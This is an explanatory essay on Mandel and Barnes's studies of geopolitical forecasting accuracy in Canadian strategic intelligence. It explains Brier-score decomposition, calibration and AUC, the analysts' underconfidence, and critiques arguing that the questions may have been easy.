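# Mandel and Barnes's 2018 study of geopolitical forecasting skill in Canadian intelligence

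## The Canadian forecasts, the measures of accuracy and the 2014 result

Strategic intelligence informs senior decision makers, such as heads of government, about political and military developments abroad. Much of it consists of forecasts, such as whether a president will win re-election or two hostile neighbours will go to war. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), David Mandel and Alan Barnes extracted 3,622 such forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and scored the 2,013 whose wording and outcome made scoring possible. The paper appeared online in October 2017 and in print in 2018, so it is usually dated 2018.

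The 2018 study followed up on *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts from a single division of analysts. The scores were good enough to call for an explanation.

### Who made the forecasts, and how

The division was the Middle East and Africa (MEA) division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat (IAS), the Canadian government's strategic intelligence analysis unit. The IAS was part of the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, and wrote for senior officials across government. In June 2024, officials told the Foreign Interference Commission, a public inquiry, that the IAS produced policy-neutral assessments from open and covert sources, along with a daily foreign intelligence brief and a weekly one for the prime minister, according to the commission's *Interview Summary*. The IAS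 no longer appears on the Privy Council Office's organisation chart of January 2026. According to the Government of Canada's *National Security and Intelligence* page, a different body, the National Security Council Secretariat, is responsible for producing assessments.

Barnes directed the MEA division. Mandel is a behavioural scientist at Defence Research and Development Canada, a government research agency, and studies judgment under uncertainty. According to Mandel's account in the magazine Policy Options, Barnes was already checking how the division's forecasts had turned out, purely as quality control, when the two met. Mandel pointed out that Barnes had in effect set up a quantitative study, and offered to do the statistics. Because Barnes was helping to grade his own office's work, it matters that outsiders judged the outcomes, as described below.

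Mandel and Irwin (2021) wrote in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations still do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, and so do not know how good the forecasts are or what biases they contain. Mandel and Barnes suggest several reasons. Analysts seldom use numbers in their forecasts, and many resist doing so. Organisations do not routinely go back and record what happened, which is slow work. Until recently, behavioural scientists had given them little clear guidance on how to measure the quality of a judgment. There may also be some nervousness about what measuring accuracy would reveal.

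The first of these obstacles is worse than it looks, because nobody can simply convert the words into numbers later. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, showed that analysts use many different phrases for uncertainty and may use some of them differently than official word lists prescribe. If "likely" means 60% to one analyst and 80% to the next, a score that assumes 75% for both uses a number neither analyst meant.

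Following the CIA veteran Sherman Kent, Barnes had already given the division a lexicon, a fixed list of words and phrases for probability, each with a stipulated number. An analyst drafting a report first sorted its judgments into three kinds: explanations of the past or present, such as the probable cause of an event; conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely"; and unconditional forecasts. Only unconditional forecasts could receive a number. The analyst's manager reviewed the sorting and had the final say.

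The number had to come from a nine-point scale running from 0 to 10, on which 5 meant even odds. The steps above the midpoint were 6, 7.5, 9 and 10, and the steps below it mirrored them (4, 2.5, 1 and 0). The chosen number appeared in brackets after the phrase in the internal version of the report. In one published example, with the sensitive details removed, it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Another uses "almost certain [9/10]". The division removed the numbers before sending the report to its readers, who saw only the phrases. Mandel says the numbers were still of some use inside the office because they reminded analysts what their own words were supposed to mean.

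The scores therefore measure the accuracy of the numerical probabilities that the verbal terms stood for. A minister who took "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-four chance would have read a different forecast from the one Mandel and Barnes scored.

A single analyst drafted each forecast, normally in long consultation with other experts and officials, and a manager reviewed it. A score therefore reflects the work of more than one person, and Mandel and Barnes call the forecast an organisational product.

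### How to score a probability

A forecast of 0.1 is not wrong just because the event happens. To grade probabilities one needs many of them and a rule, and the standard rule is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$\bar{B} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability that the analyst gave to event $i$, $N$ is the number of forecasts, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that then happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a forecast of 0.75 for an event that does not happen scores (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625. The two average about 0.286, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 0.5 to every question. The rule is also "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

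The trouble with a single Brier score is that it mixes the forecaster's skill with the unpredictability of the events. Mandel and Barnes therefore split it into three parts:

$$\bar{B} = \text{outcome variance} - \text{discrimination} + \text{calibration}$$

A hypothetical analyst makes 20 forecasts, assigning a probability of 0.75 to ten events and 0.25 to ten others. Nine of the first ten events happen, and one of the second ten does.

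*Outcome variance* depends only on the share of events that happen, $\bar{o}$. It equals $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A forecaster who gave $\bar{o}$ as the probability of every event would have a Brier score equal to the outcome variance.

*Discrimination* is how well forecasts separate events that occur from events that do not. It is measured as the average squared difference between the share of events that happened at each probability level and the overall share. Here the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the overall share is 0.5, so both squared differences are 0.16, as is their average. Dividing this by the outcome variance of 0.25 gives the proportion of variance explained, 64%.

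*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which the events occur. The calibration index averages the squared differences between the two, so a lower score is better. This analyst gave a probability of 0.75 to events that occurred 90% of the time, and 0.25 to events that occurred 10% of the time. Both differences are 0.15, so the index is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225.

The Brier score is then 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.0225 = 0.1125. The analyst in the example is *underconfident*, because both stated probabilities are closer to 0.5 than the observed frequencies. If the analyst had sorted the events the same way but given probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the calibration term would have been zero and the score would have dropped to 0.09. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would have been overconfident. Someone who answered 0.5 to all 20 questions would be perfectly calibrated, but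 the forecasts would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't.

A second measure of discrimination is the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve treats forecasts above it as a "yes" and plots the share of events that happened and were forecast "yes" against the share of events that did not happen but were forecast "yes". The area is 0.5 for no discrimination and 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so an underconfident forecaster can have an excellent AUC. The imaginary analyst's AUC is 0.90, and it stays the same if the forecasts move to 0.9 and 0.1.

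### What Mandel and Barnes found in 2014

The 2014 study covered reports that 15 analysts in the MEA division wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. Mandel and Barnes counted 3,881 judgments in these reports, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. When a report repeated a forecast, they recorded only the first instance. The final set of 1,514 forecasts excludes, among others, those without a numerical probability or a clear outcome.

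Two subject-matter experts decided whether each event had happened. They came from outside the division, so they were not judging their own forecasts. Each coded a separate batch, and both coded the same 50 forecasts to check for consistency. They agreed on 90% of those, though 50 is a small sample for a set this size.

The mean Brier score was 0.074, which is the outcome variance (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). That variance implies that outcomes split roughly 60 to 40, so the analysts could not have scored well by always predicting that nothing would happen. Someone who forecast the overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes (0.182 / 0.240).

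The AUC was 0.940. A simpler count, which ignores how far each forecast was from 0.5, happens to give a similar figure: 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 0.5, meaning above it for events that happened and at or below it for events that did not. Few forecasts fell between 0.4 and 0.6, so the analysts were not being cautious by staying near the middle of the scale.

Calibration was good, but not as good as summaries of the study suggest. In Policy Options, Mandel illustrated it by saying that about 75% of the events given a 75% probability occurred. Yet the square root of the calibration index, which expresses the typical gap in probability terms, was 12.7 percentage points, which is not negligible. The error is less serious than it looks because it was mostly underconfidence, much of which a mechanical correction can remove after the fact. The analysts' forecasts were more cautious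 than their knowledge justified. Mandel and Barnes computed a signed index that is negative for underconfidence and positive for overconfidence (the imaginary analyst above would get −0.15). The division's value was −0.076, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.082 to −0.070. Even without correction, the calibration term accounts for only 0.016 of the 0.074. The remaining 0.058 reflects the analysts' failure to fully distinguish events that would occur from those that would not.

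Mandel and Barnes consider underconfidence less harmful than overconfidence in intelligence analysis. An underconfident forecast gives a decision maker less information than the analyst could have supplied, whereas an overconfident one conveys unjustified certainty. That seems fair, but underconfidence also does harm when a government prepares for a war that its analysts should have all but ruled out.

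*A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2014) analysed 1,422 forecasts from intelligence memoranda and interdepartmental committee reports. It had much the same result, finding that the forecasts were of high quality and that their main bias was underconfidence. It adds little independent support because it is a related analysis from the same research programme. The data published by the government are more useful to a sceptic. The open-data record for *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2020) lists the forecasts' probabilities, outcomes and Brier scores, their ratings for difficulty, importance and time frame, and the analysts' experience, so anyone can redo the calculations.

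### Experience, importance and time frame

Senior analysts discriminated significantly better than junior ones, with an AUC of 0.951 against 0.909 (P = 0.025). Seven of the 15 analysts counted as senior, two of them only from partway through the period. Senior analysts wrote 1,027 of the forecasts, or 68%.

This result calls for some caution, partly because Barnes personally assigned people to the two groups. Assignment depended mostly on whether they had more than four years at the IAS, with exceptions for those who arrived with similar experience or had worked or travelled extensively in their region. The significance test also treats the forecasts as independent, although they came from only 15 people, so it probably overstates the certainty that experience was the cause. Seniority made no detectable difference to underconfidence.

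Experts rated each forecast as being of greater or lesser importance for policy. Importance had no detectable effect on discrimination, but the more important forecasts were more underconfident, with a median signed index of −0.071, compared with −0.044 for the others. This difference remained after Mandel and Barnes accounted for the difficulty of each forecast. They interpret it as a sign of a professional norm of caution, under which analysts hedge more when the stakes are higher.

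Mandel and Barnes found no significant difference in discrimination or underconfidence between forecasts with a time frame of up to six months and those with a longer one, from six months to about a year. They had thought the longer time frame might produce better results, much as a larger dartboard is easier to hit.

### The contrast with Tetlock's experts

Few people who knew the research would have predicted these numbers. Mandel and Barnes mention weather forecasters and bridge players as professions that give well-calibrated probabilities, but political experts had not seemed to do so. The main evidence was Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a large study of political experts' forecasts. The experts beat undergraduates, but even the best experts, the "foxes", clearly lost to the better statistical models that Tetlock tested. Tetlock took the label from the philosopher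 Isaiah Berlin, who used it for thinkers who draw on many ideas instead of one big one.

Tetlock's best forecasters explained about 20% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 76% for the MEA division. The typical calibration gap was 25% smaller in the Canadian data, which implies that the gap in Tetlock's data was about 17 percentage points. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, and their experience made no difference to their accuracy.

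Mandel warned in Policy Options that the two studies differ in too many ways to support quick explanations, whether those credit the intelligence community with a victory or explain away its good result. His warning is well founded, because Tetlock's experts and the Canadian analysts answered different questions, and the proportion of variance explained depends on the questions as well as on the people answering them. Tetlock's experts also knew that researchers would analyse their answers anonymously and in bulk, while the Canadians were writing for their own government under their managers' supervision.

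That left the 2018 study with three explanations of the 2014 result to test. The first is that the MEA division was a special case, because its lexicon, recorded numbers and managerial review made its forecasts better than other analysts' would be. The second is accountability, since people who must defend a forecast to sceptical bosses and readers may take more care over it than people who answer a researcher's questionnaire. The third, and least flattering, is that the forecasts scored well because most of the questions had fairly obvious answers.

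## Whether the accuracy held outside one division

Barnes's procedures are a plausible source of the accuracy. An analyst who must write either 7.5 or 9 beside a phrase has to decide which is right, and a manager who sees a 9 can ask why it isn't a 7.5. The shared lexicon also kept the analysts' phrases consistent. Mandel says in Policy Options that Barnes introduced these standards to foster analytical rigour. If they produced the accuracy, Canadian analysts who worked without them should have been noticeably less accurate.

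If accountability is the cause, however, the accuracy should persist outside the division, because strategic analysts in general answer to managers and sceptical readers. Hal Arkes and James Kajdasz proposed this explanation in 2011, after seeing preliminary results from the MEA division. They argued that its analysts faced far more severe pressure to justify themselves than Tetlock's experts did. Mandel and Barnes connect this to older psychology experiments, in which people who expected to defend their judgments processed information more deeply and were less overconfident when predicting other people's personalities. Analysts who have to defend a forecast also hear objections from managers and colleagues, which may improve it.

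### The 2018 sample and how words became numbers

Mandel and Barnes began with 3,622 forecasts. According to Mandel's later chapter in the NATO research report SAS-114, 2,629 of these had a clear outcome, and 2,013 of those were also worded precisely enough to translate into a probability. The MEA division wrote 1,735 of the 2,013 (86%), and the other 278 came from outside it.

The 2014 study had used the numbers that MEA analysts recorded beside their phrases. The 2018 study used the phrases themselves, to score everyone on the same scale. It converted each phrase to the median number that people attached to it, as reported in Mandel's 2015 paper *Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts From the Intelligence Consumer's Perspective*. For example, the division's lexicon set "almost certain" at 0.90, but the median reading was 0.95.

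This treats both groups the same way and comes closer to what a reader of the finished report would have understood, but the scores no longer measure exactly what the analyst had in mind. For example, an MEA analyst who wrote "almost certain [9/10]" was scored as having forecast 0.95.

### The comparison

Mandel's chapter gives these results for the two groups:

| | MEA division | Outside the division |
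|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 1,735 | 278 |
| Brier score | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Confidence bias (negative = underconfident) | −0.08 | −0.03 |

The Brier scores are almost identical, which is evidence against the idea that good forecasts depended on Barnes's procedures. Mandel and Irwin similarly found in 2021 that the forecasts were accurate and underconfident whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers to them. However, they used data from the earlier studies, so this is a further analysis of the same programme's forecasts rather than a new test.

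The near-tie is imprecise because the outside group made only 278 forecasts, so a few bad misses could change its score a lot. A forecast of 0.95 scores 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it doesn't, so five more misses at 0.95 would have raised the group's score from 0.058 to about 0.074.

The AUCs are also consistent with a real difference. At 0.96, the MEA division's forecasts rank about 4% of pairs of events in the wrong order, and at 0.93, the outside group's rank about 7% wrongly. In 2014 the standard error of the AUC was 0.007 for 1,514 forecasts. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so for 278 similar forecasts it would be about 0.016, and the plausible range for the outside group would be about 0.90 to 0.96. That range includes the MEA division's score as well as values that would make the outside analysts clearly worse, so failing to find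 a significant difference in a sample this small doesn't show that the groups were equally good. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because forecasts by the same analyst or about the same crisis tend to succeed or fail together.

Accuracy did not collapse outside the division, at least for the forecasts scored in the comparison. If the procedures had accounted for most of the accuracy, the outside forecasts should have been much closer to guesswork than their AUC of 0.93 indicates.

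The procedures could have mattered a great deal without affecting these scores. Mandel and Barnes could score a forecast only if its wording was clear enough, and a lexicon is meant to make wording clear. Its main benefit may have been to make more of the division's forecasts definite enough to score, which a comparison of only the scored forecasts would not show.

The result also supports accountability less strongly than it counts against the procedures. Everyone in the sample was accountable, so the comparison can't show how analysts perform without accountability. Subject expertise, secret sources, long consultation and easy questions could each have produced the same pattern, and none of them was unique to the MEA division.

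### How much of the 2018 study was new

The Brier score for the MEA division was 0.074 in 2014 and 0.059 in 2018. This does not mean that its forecasting improved, because the two studies assigned different probabilities to the same words, and more extreme probabilities usually give underconfident analysts a better score. For example, raising "almost certain" from 0.90 to 0.95 improves the average score if events described that way happen more than 92.5% of the time.

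The effect could be large, because Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that a formula for making the forecasts more extreme (described below) cut the calibration term from 0.016 to 0.0018. That alone would have lowered the division's Brier score to about 0.060, without the analysts knowing any more about the future. This effect probably isn't the full explanation, because the division's confidence bias in 2018 was still −0.08, much the same as in 2014. The two sets of forecasts also differ, and a different mix of outcomes can change a Brier score by itself.

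The 2014 and 2018 sets seem to overlap heavily. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) cite the two papers together as one "analysis of over 2000 forecasts". Two separate sets would total 3,527 forecasts, so the 1,735 MEA forecasts probably include most of the 1,514 from 2014. If so, the 2018 result for the division largely rescores old forecasts, and the independent evidence comes mainly from the 278 forecasts made outside it. Comparing sources was not entirely new either, since Mandel and colleagues had already sorted 1,422 forecasts by organisational source in their technical report of March 2014.

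The abstract of the 2018 paper mentions no new test of the effect of analysts' experience, so the finding that senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones is still based on the 15 people in the 2014 study.

### Why the analysts were underconfident

Mandel and Barnes think accountability made the analysts cautious as well as accurate. Their best evidence is that the MEA analysts were underconfident on both easy and hard questions, and more so on the hard ones, with a median signed index of −0.044 for easier forecasts and −0.106 for harder ones. People are usually overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. In Policy Options, Mandel attributes the analysts' departure from this pattern to the pressure to get the harder and more important calls right.

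Analysts may also hedge their forecasts to avoid blame, which Kelly and Mandel mention as a possible incentive in day-to-day intelligence work. Conscientious caution and self-protection would look much the same in the data, although analysts who cared only about protecting themselves would presumably have used the middle of the scale more than these analysts did.

Some of the underconfidence may have arisen without any special motive. Mandel points out that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. The division's scale also had no value between 9/10 and certainty, so an analyst who thought an event 96% likely had to understate or overstate its probability. This gap was probably a minor cause, because Mandel and Barnes treated "almost certain" as 0.95 in the 2018 study and the division's bias did not shrink.

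The outside group's bias of −0.03 does not fit the accountability explanation well, because those analysts also had to answer for their forecasts yet were much closer to neutral than Barnes's analysts. The gap may be noise, or it may come from how the two groups used particular phrases. Barnes's procedures may instead have made his analysts more cautious without making them more accurate.

If so, writing down a number is unlikely to be the reason. *Behavioral consequences of probabilistic precision*, a set of survey experiments with national security professionals, found that giving numerical estimates magnified overconfidence, especially among the people who were worst at the task. However, the survey respondents had no manager to question their estimates, and that questioning may be the part of the procedure that matters.

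### Correcting the forecasts afterwards

To correct the underconfidence, Mandel and Barnes tried a formula in 2014 that replaces each forecast $f$ with a more extreme one, $t$:

$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a}$$

When $a$ is 1, the forecasts don't change. Larger values push forecasts towards 0 or 1, but leave a forecast of 0.5 unchanged. Mandel and Barnes tried values of $a$ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and got the best calibration at 2.2, which turns a forecast of 0.75 into about 0.92. At that value, the typical gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

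The division's scale had no 0.92, so they then moved each result to the nearest value that it did have. In practice this shifts most forecasts one step towards the nearer end of the scale:

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

This simpler version left a typical gap of 4.6 points, nearly as small as the formula's. An office could apply it from a printed card.

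The correction has a problem at the ends of the table, though, where it turns "very unlikely" into impossible and "almost certain" into certain. The Brier score limits the penalty for a single forecast to 1, but under the logarithmic score, another standard rule for grading probabilities, the penalty is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of 0. The correction also removes the difference between a 2% chance and no chance, which can matter a good deal to a government deciding whether to prepare for a war.

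Mandel and Barnes also chose the value 2.2 using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement. This overstates the improvement, though probably not by much, since they fitted only one parameter to 1,514 forecasts. Using the correction in another unit is riskier. Suppose that events given a probability of 0.75 there happen 80% of the time. The analysts are underconfident by 5 points, and moving their forecasts to 0.9 would make them overconfident by 10.

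The outside group's smaller bias suggests this could happen even within Canadian intelligence. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations not to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own record. They add that regular readers may already have learned to treat a cautious source's "likely" as "very likely". If the source then corrects its forecasts without telling them, those readers will correct them again.

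### Confidence among other officials and analysts

Most national security officials seem to need the opposite correction, toward less certainty. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending four advanced military education programmes, including the Canadian Forces College. Most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Moving those answers up one step to 100%, as in the table above, would have widened the gap between the stated probability and the share of true statements from 33 points to 43.

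The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have received by answering 50% every time. They gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. All nineteen groups were overconfident, as were the officials who answered with phrases instead of numbers. The statements those officials called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. The overconfidence was even worse on questions about future events.

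This doesn't contradict the Canadian result, because Friedman measured quick personal judgments on a wide range of topics. The MEA analysts wrote about their own regions, took their time, consulted colleagues and chose what to forecast. If Canadian analysts start with similar instincts, something between the first hunch and the finished report must turn overconfidence into slight underconfidence. Friedman notes that groups can reduce or amplify their members' biases, so review by an organisation doesn't guarantee an improvement.

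Kelly and Mandel came closer to testing this, because they tested Canadian analysts away from their managers and readers. They gave 70 analysts questions about the populations of large cities, before and after a commercial training course of three to four hours. They expected the analysts to be overconfident before the training because there was little accountability, and on one task they were. The analysts gave ranges that were supposed to have a 90% chance of containing a city's population, but over the two rounds the ranges contained it only about 56% of the time. When the same analysts judged whether statements comparing two cities were true, however, they were underconfident even before the training. Analysts can evidently be underconfident without a sceptical boss, which weakens the case that accountability explains the MEA division's caution.

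The training made the analysts less confident on both tasks, which helped with the ranges but worsened their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions. The people who improved most on one task did not tend to improve on the other, though one might expect them to if the course had taught them to judge their own knowledge better. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly taught them to lower their confidence. Friedman's much shorter training seems to have worked the same way. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Either course might well have made the MEA division's forecasts worse.

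There is less evidence on finished intelligence from other countries, and it is less encouraging. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared US intelligence reports with a prediction market, in which participants trade on the outcomes of events. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to what happened, and reading the reports did not, on average, make readers more accurate. Friedman describes the study's 99 forecasts as poorly calibrated overall, overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

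In a 2019 commentary, Mandel argued that it was too soon to tell whether the US intelligence community's prediction market was more accurate than the reports. One problem is that the reports' probabilities came from readers' interpretations, so some of the error may be the readers'. Mandel and Irwin found that this can matter in the Canadian data too, where accuracy fell substantially when they assumed that readers relied on their own interpretations of the phrases. The 2018 scores used median interpretations, which hide much of this loss because they average out the disagreement between readers. Still, American analysts also have managers and sceptical readers, so if accountability were enough to produce well-calibrated forecasts, theirs should have looked more like the Canadian ones.

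## Whether the forecasts were accurate because the questions were easy

An analyst who writes that a secure dictator will almost certainly still be in power in six months will usually be right, but so would most newspaper readers. If the MEA division's forecasts were mostly this easy, their good scores are not evidence of skill. Mandel calls the view that easy questions explain the scores the "facile-forecasting hypothesis".

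### Tetlock and Mellers's objection

About two weeks after the 2014 study appeared, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out in *Judging political judgment* that more than half of its forecasts had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01. A forecast could score that well only if the analyst gave a probability of 0 or 0.1 to an event that did not happen, or 0.9 or 1 to one that did. Tetlock and Mellers concluded that Mandel and Barnes had focused on questions that the analysts could answer almost perfectly.

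These near-perfect forecasts greatly improved the average. The overall mean score was 0.074, so the remaining forecasts must have averaged at least 0.138, which is better than guessing but much less striking. However, a brilliant forecaster would also get many scores near zero on hard questions, so these scores alone don't show whether the analysts' questions were easy or hard.

The forecasts were also short-range. About 59% covered periods of less than six months and 96% less than a year, whereas the experts in Tetlock's 2005 study did worst on questions that often covered five years or more. Mandel and Barnes had found no difference in discrimination between their shorter and longer forecasts, but comparing six months with a year provides little evidence about forecasts five years ahead.

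Tetlock and Mellers compared the problem to weather forecasting. A forecaster in Phoenix, where the weather hardly varies, will get a better Brier score than an equally good one in St. Louis. Outcomes in the 2014 study split roughly 60 to 40, but this doesn't show that the questions were harder than Phoenix's, because the split depends on how analysts word their forecasts. The events that Mandel and Barnes scored included negative ones, such as a president not being elected. If forecasters in Phoenix were asked on half the days whether it would rain, and on the other half whether it would stay dry, the correct answers would split about evenly between yes and no, although the questions would be just as easy.

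Mandel and Barnes had experts rate each forecast as easier or harder, and the experts rated 55% as harder. Tetlock and Mellers asked, "Harder than what?" The raters had no outside standard, so the harder Canadian questions could still have been easy compared with those in Tetlock's 2005 study. They also rated the questions after the events, when knowing the outcome can change how predictable it seems. For example, if an analyst had to say whether China and Japan would have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date, and no clash occurred, a rater might call the question easy, even though one junior officer opening fire could have changed the answer. Tetlock and Mellers would have preferred ratings made in advance, but they admitted that these are also hard to make, because raters have to predict how unpredictable the world will be.

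Their own research group had won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The group's best teams had Brier scores similar to the Canadians' over similar time frames. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of the tournament, uses a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so its figures can't be compared directly with the Canadians'. A 75% forecast of something that happens scores 0.125 on that scale, but 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams answered different questions from the Canadians, so the Phoenix problem applies to this comparison as well.

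A good average score can hide an error on the most important forecast. Tetlock and Mellers imagined analysts whose only error was failing to predict World War III. In a set of 2,013 forecasts, giving a 5% chance to a war that then breaks out adds less than 0.0005 to the mean Brier score. Tetlock and Mellers concluded that neither Tetlock's earlier study nor the Canadian one could establish how well analysts typically forecast, and that researchers needed a much wider range of forecasters, organisations and questions. They did not claim to have shown that the Canadian questions were easy.

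### The 2014 difficulty ratings

The forecasts that raters labelled "harder" were less accurate, whatever the raters meant by the word. The AUC was 0.966 for the easier forecasts and 0.913 for the harder ones, a larger gap than chance would plausibly produce (P < 0.001). Even among the harder forecasts, analysts gave an event that happened a higher probability than one that didn't about 91% of the time, which is very good if the questions were hard in absolute terms.

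Hindsight could have distorted the gap in accuracy between easier and harder questions in either direction. If the raters took a failed forecast as a sign that the question had been hard, they would have put more of the failures in the harder group. If the outcomes they already knew seemed inevitable, they would have put some hard questions in the easier group. Barnes, who had run the division, also reviewed the ratings, and he and the raters settled disagreements by discussion.

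Mandel and Barnes also used these ratings to test whether the division was underconfident because its questions were easy. The analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts, the opposite of what would be expected if easy questions were the cause. Mandel and Barnes attributed this to caution. Difficulty predicted underconfidence better than the other rating did, but together the two accounted for only about an eighth of its variation.

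Another possible reason for the greater underconfidence on harder questions is that less extreme forecasts leave more room for it. A forecast of 0.9 can be too cautious by at most 10 percentage points, while a forecast of 0.75 can be too cautious by 25. If analysts chose less extreme probabilities for the questions they found harder, and those questions were in fact nearly as easy to predict as the rest, the harder group would show more underconfidence almost automatically.

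### The key-judgment test

In their 2018 study, Mandel and Barnes tested the easy-question explanation in two ways that did not depend on anyone's ratings of difficulty. One used key judgments, the main conclusions highlighted at the start of an intelligence report. An office presumably puts its most important conclusions there, so they are less likely to be trivial than forecasts scattered through the text. If trivial forecasts were raising the average, key judgments should have been less accurate, but Mandel and Barnes found that they were just as accurate.

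This is useful evidence against padding, the idea that analysts raised their score by filling their reports with safe predictions. It is weaker evidence against the idea that even the main questions had fairly obvious answers, because important questions can be easy. In 2014 the correlation between the ratings of importance and difficulty was only 0.17. If half the forecasts were important, this correlation would mean that about 63% of the important forecasts were harder ones, compared with 47% of the others.

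A difference this small in the share of harder forecasts would barely show in the results. Harder forecasts had an AUC 0.053 lower than easier ones, so a group with 17 percentage points more of them should score about 0.01 lower. The standard error for the whole 2014 sample was 0.007. If key judgments are as loosely related to difficulty as importance was, Mandel and Barnes would probably have found no clear drop in accuracy, even though harder questions did lower it.

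Key judgments may also differ from other forecasts in ways that hide the effect of difficulty on accuracy. An office has some reason to lead with the conclusions it is surest of, which would make key judgments easier than Mandel and Barnes assumed. Managers probably also examine key judgments more closely, which could make them more accurate even if the questions were harder.

### The near-certainty test

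In the other test, Mandel and Barnes treated an analyst's near-certainty, meaning a probability of 0.05 or lower or 0.95 or higher, as a sign that the question was easy. About 40% of the scored forecasts were this extreme, according to Mandel's chapter in the NATO report. If easy questions explained the accuracy, these forecasts should have had better calibration and discrimination than the rest, but they were no better on either measure.

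The published accounts of the discrimination result differ. In the abstract of the 2018 paper, Mandel and Barnes write that near-certain forecasts "did not discriminate as well as less certain forecasts". In the NATO chapter, Mandel reports no significant difference. Neither result would be expected if the forecasts were accurate because the questions were easy, and worse discrimination among the near-certain forecasts would be especially odd.

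More certain forecasts normally discriminate better. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.95 to half of a set of events and 0.05 to the other half, the AUC is 0.95. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 and calibration is still perfect, the AUC is 0.75. Near-certain forecasts should therefore have discriminated better than less certain ones in any competent office, so something must have cancelled their advantage.

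One possible explanation for a lower AUC is a lopsided mix of forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 0.95 to half the events and 0.05 to the rest has an AUC of 0.95. If the same forecaster gives 0.95 to 90% of the events and 0.05 to the rest, the AUC falls to about 0.84, even though calibration and the certainty of each forecast are unchanged. AUCs are therefore hard to compare unless both groups have a similar balance of high and low probabilities.

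Underconfidence is the other possible explanation, and it weakens the test more. A near-certain forecast can be too cautious by at most 5 points. The average bias across all 2,013 forecasts was about −0.07, so the less certain forecasts must have been too cautious by roughly 9 points or more on average. That is hard to reconcile with equal calibration in the two groups, unless "no difference" means only that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The correction that worked best in 2014 also suggests underconfidence, because it moved forecasts of 0.75 to about 0.92. Analysts this cautious must often have called an event merely "likely" when the outcome was nearly settled. The less certain group therefore probably contained plenty of easy questions too, and if nearly all the questions were easy, one would expect similar results in both groups.

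A near-certain forecast also doesn't always mean that the question was easy. An analyst with a good source inside a foreign cabinet can be 95% sure of a decision that outsiders would give a 50% chance. The question is hard, and governments pay analysts for the kind of expertise that lets them answer it with near certainty.

Comparing raw Brier scores would not have shown whether the forecasters' certainty came from knowledge or from easy questions. A calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of $f$ can expect an average score of $f(1-f)$, which is 0.0475 at 0.95 and 0.1875 at 0.75. Near-certain forecasts would therefore get a much better (lower) score than less certain ones, whatever the source of the certainty.

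### Why a fair test needs several forecasters

Each Canadian forecast came from one analyst's draft, so a good score could reflect a good analyst or an easy question. Having a second group answer the same questions could show which. Suppose the division scores 0.06 on 100 questions. If well-read outsiders answering on the same day also score 0.06, the division's expertise and secret sources added nothing measurable, but they added a great deal if the outsiders score a worse 0.20.

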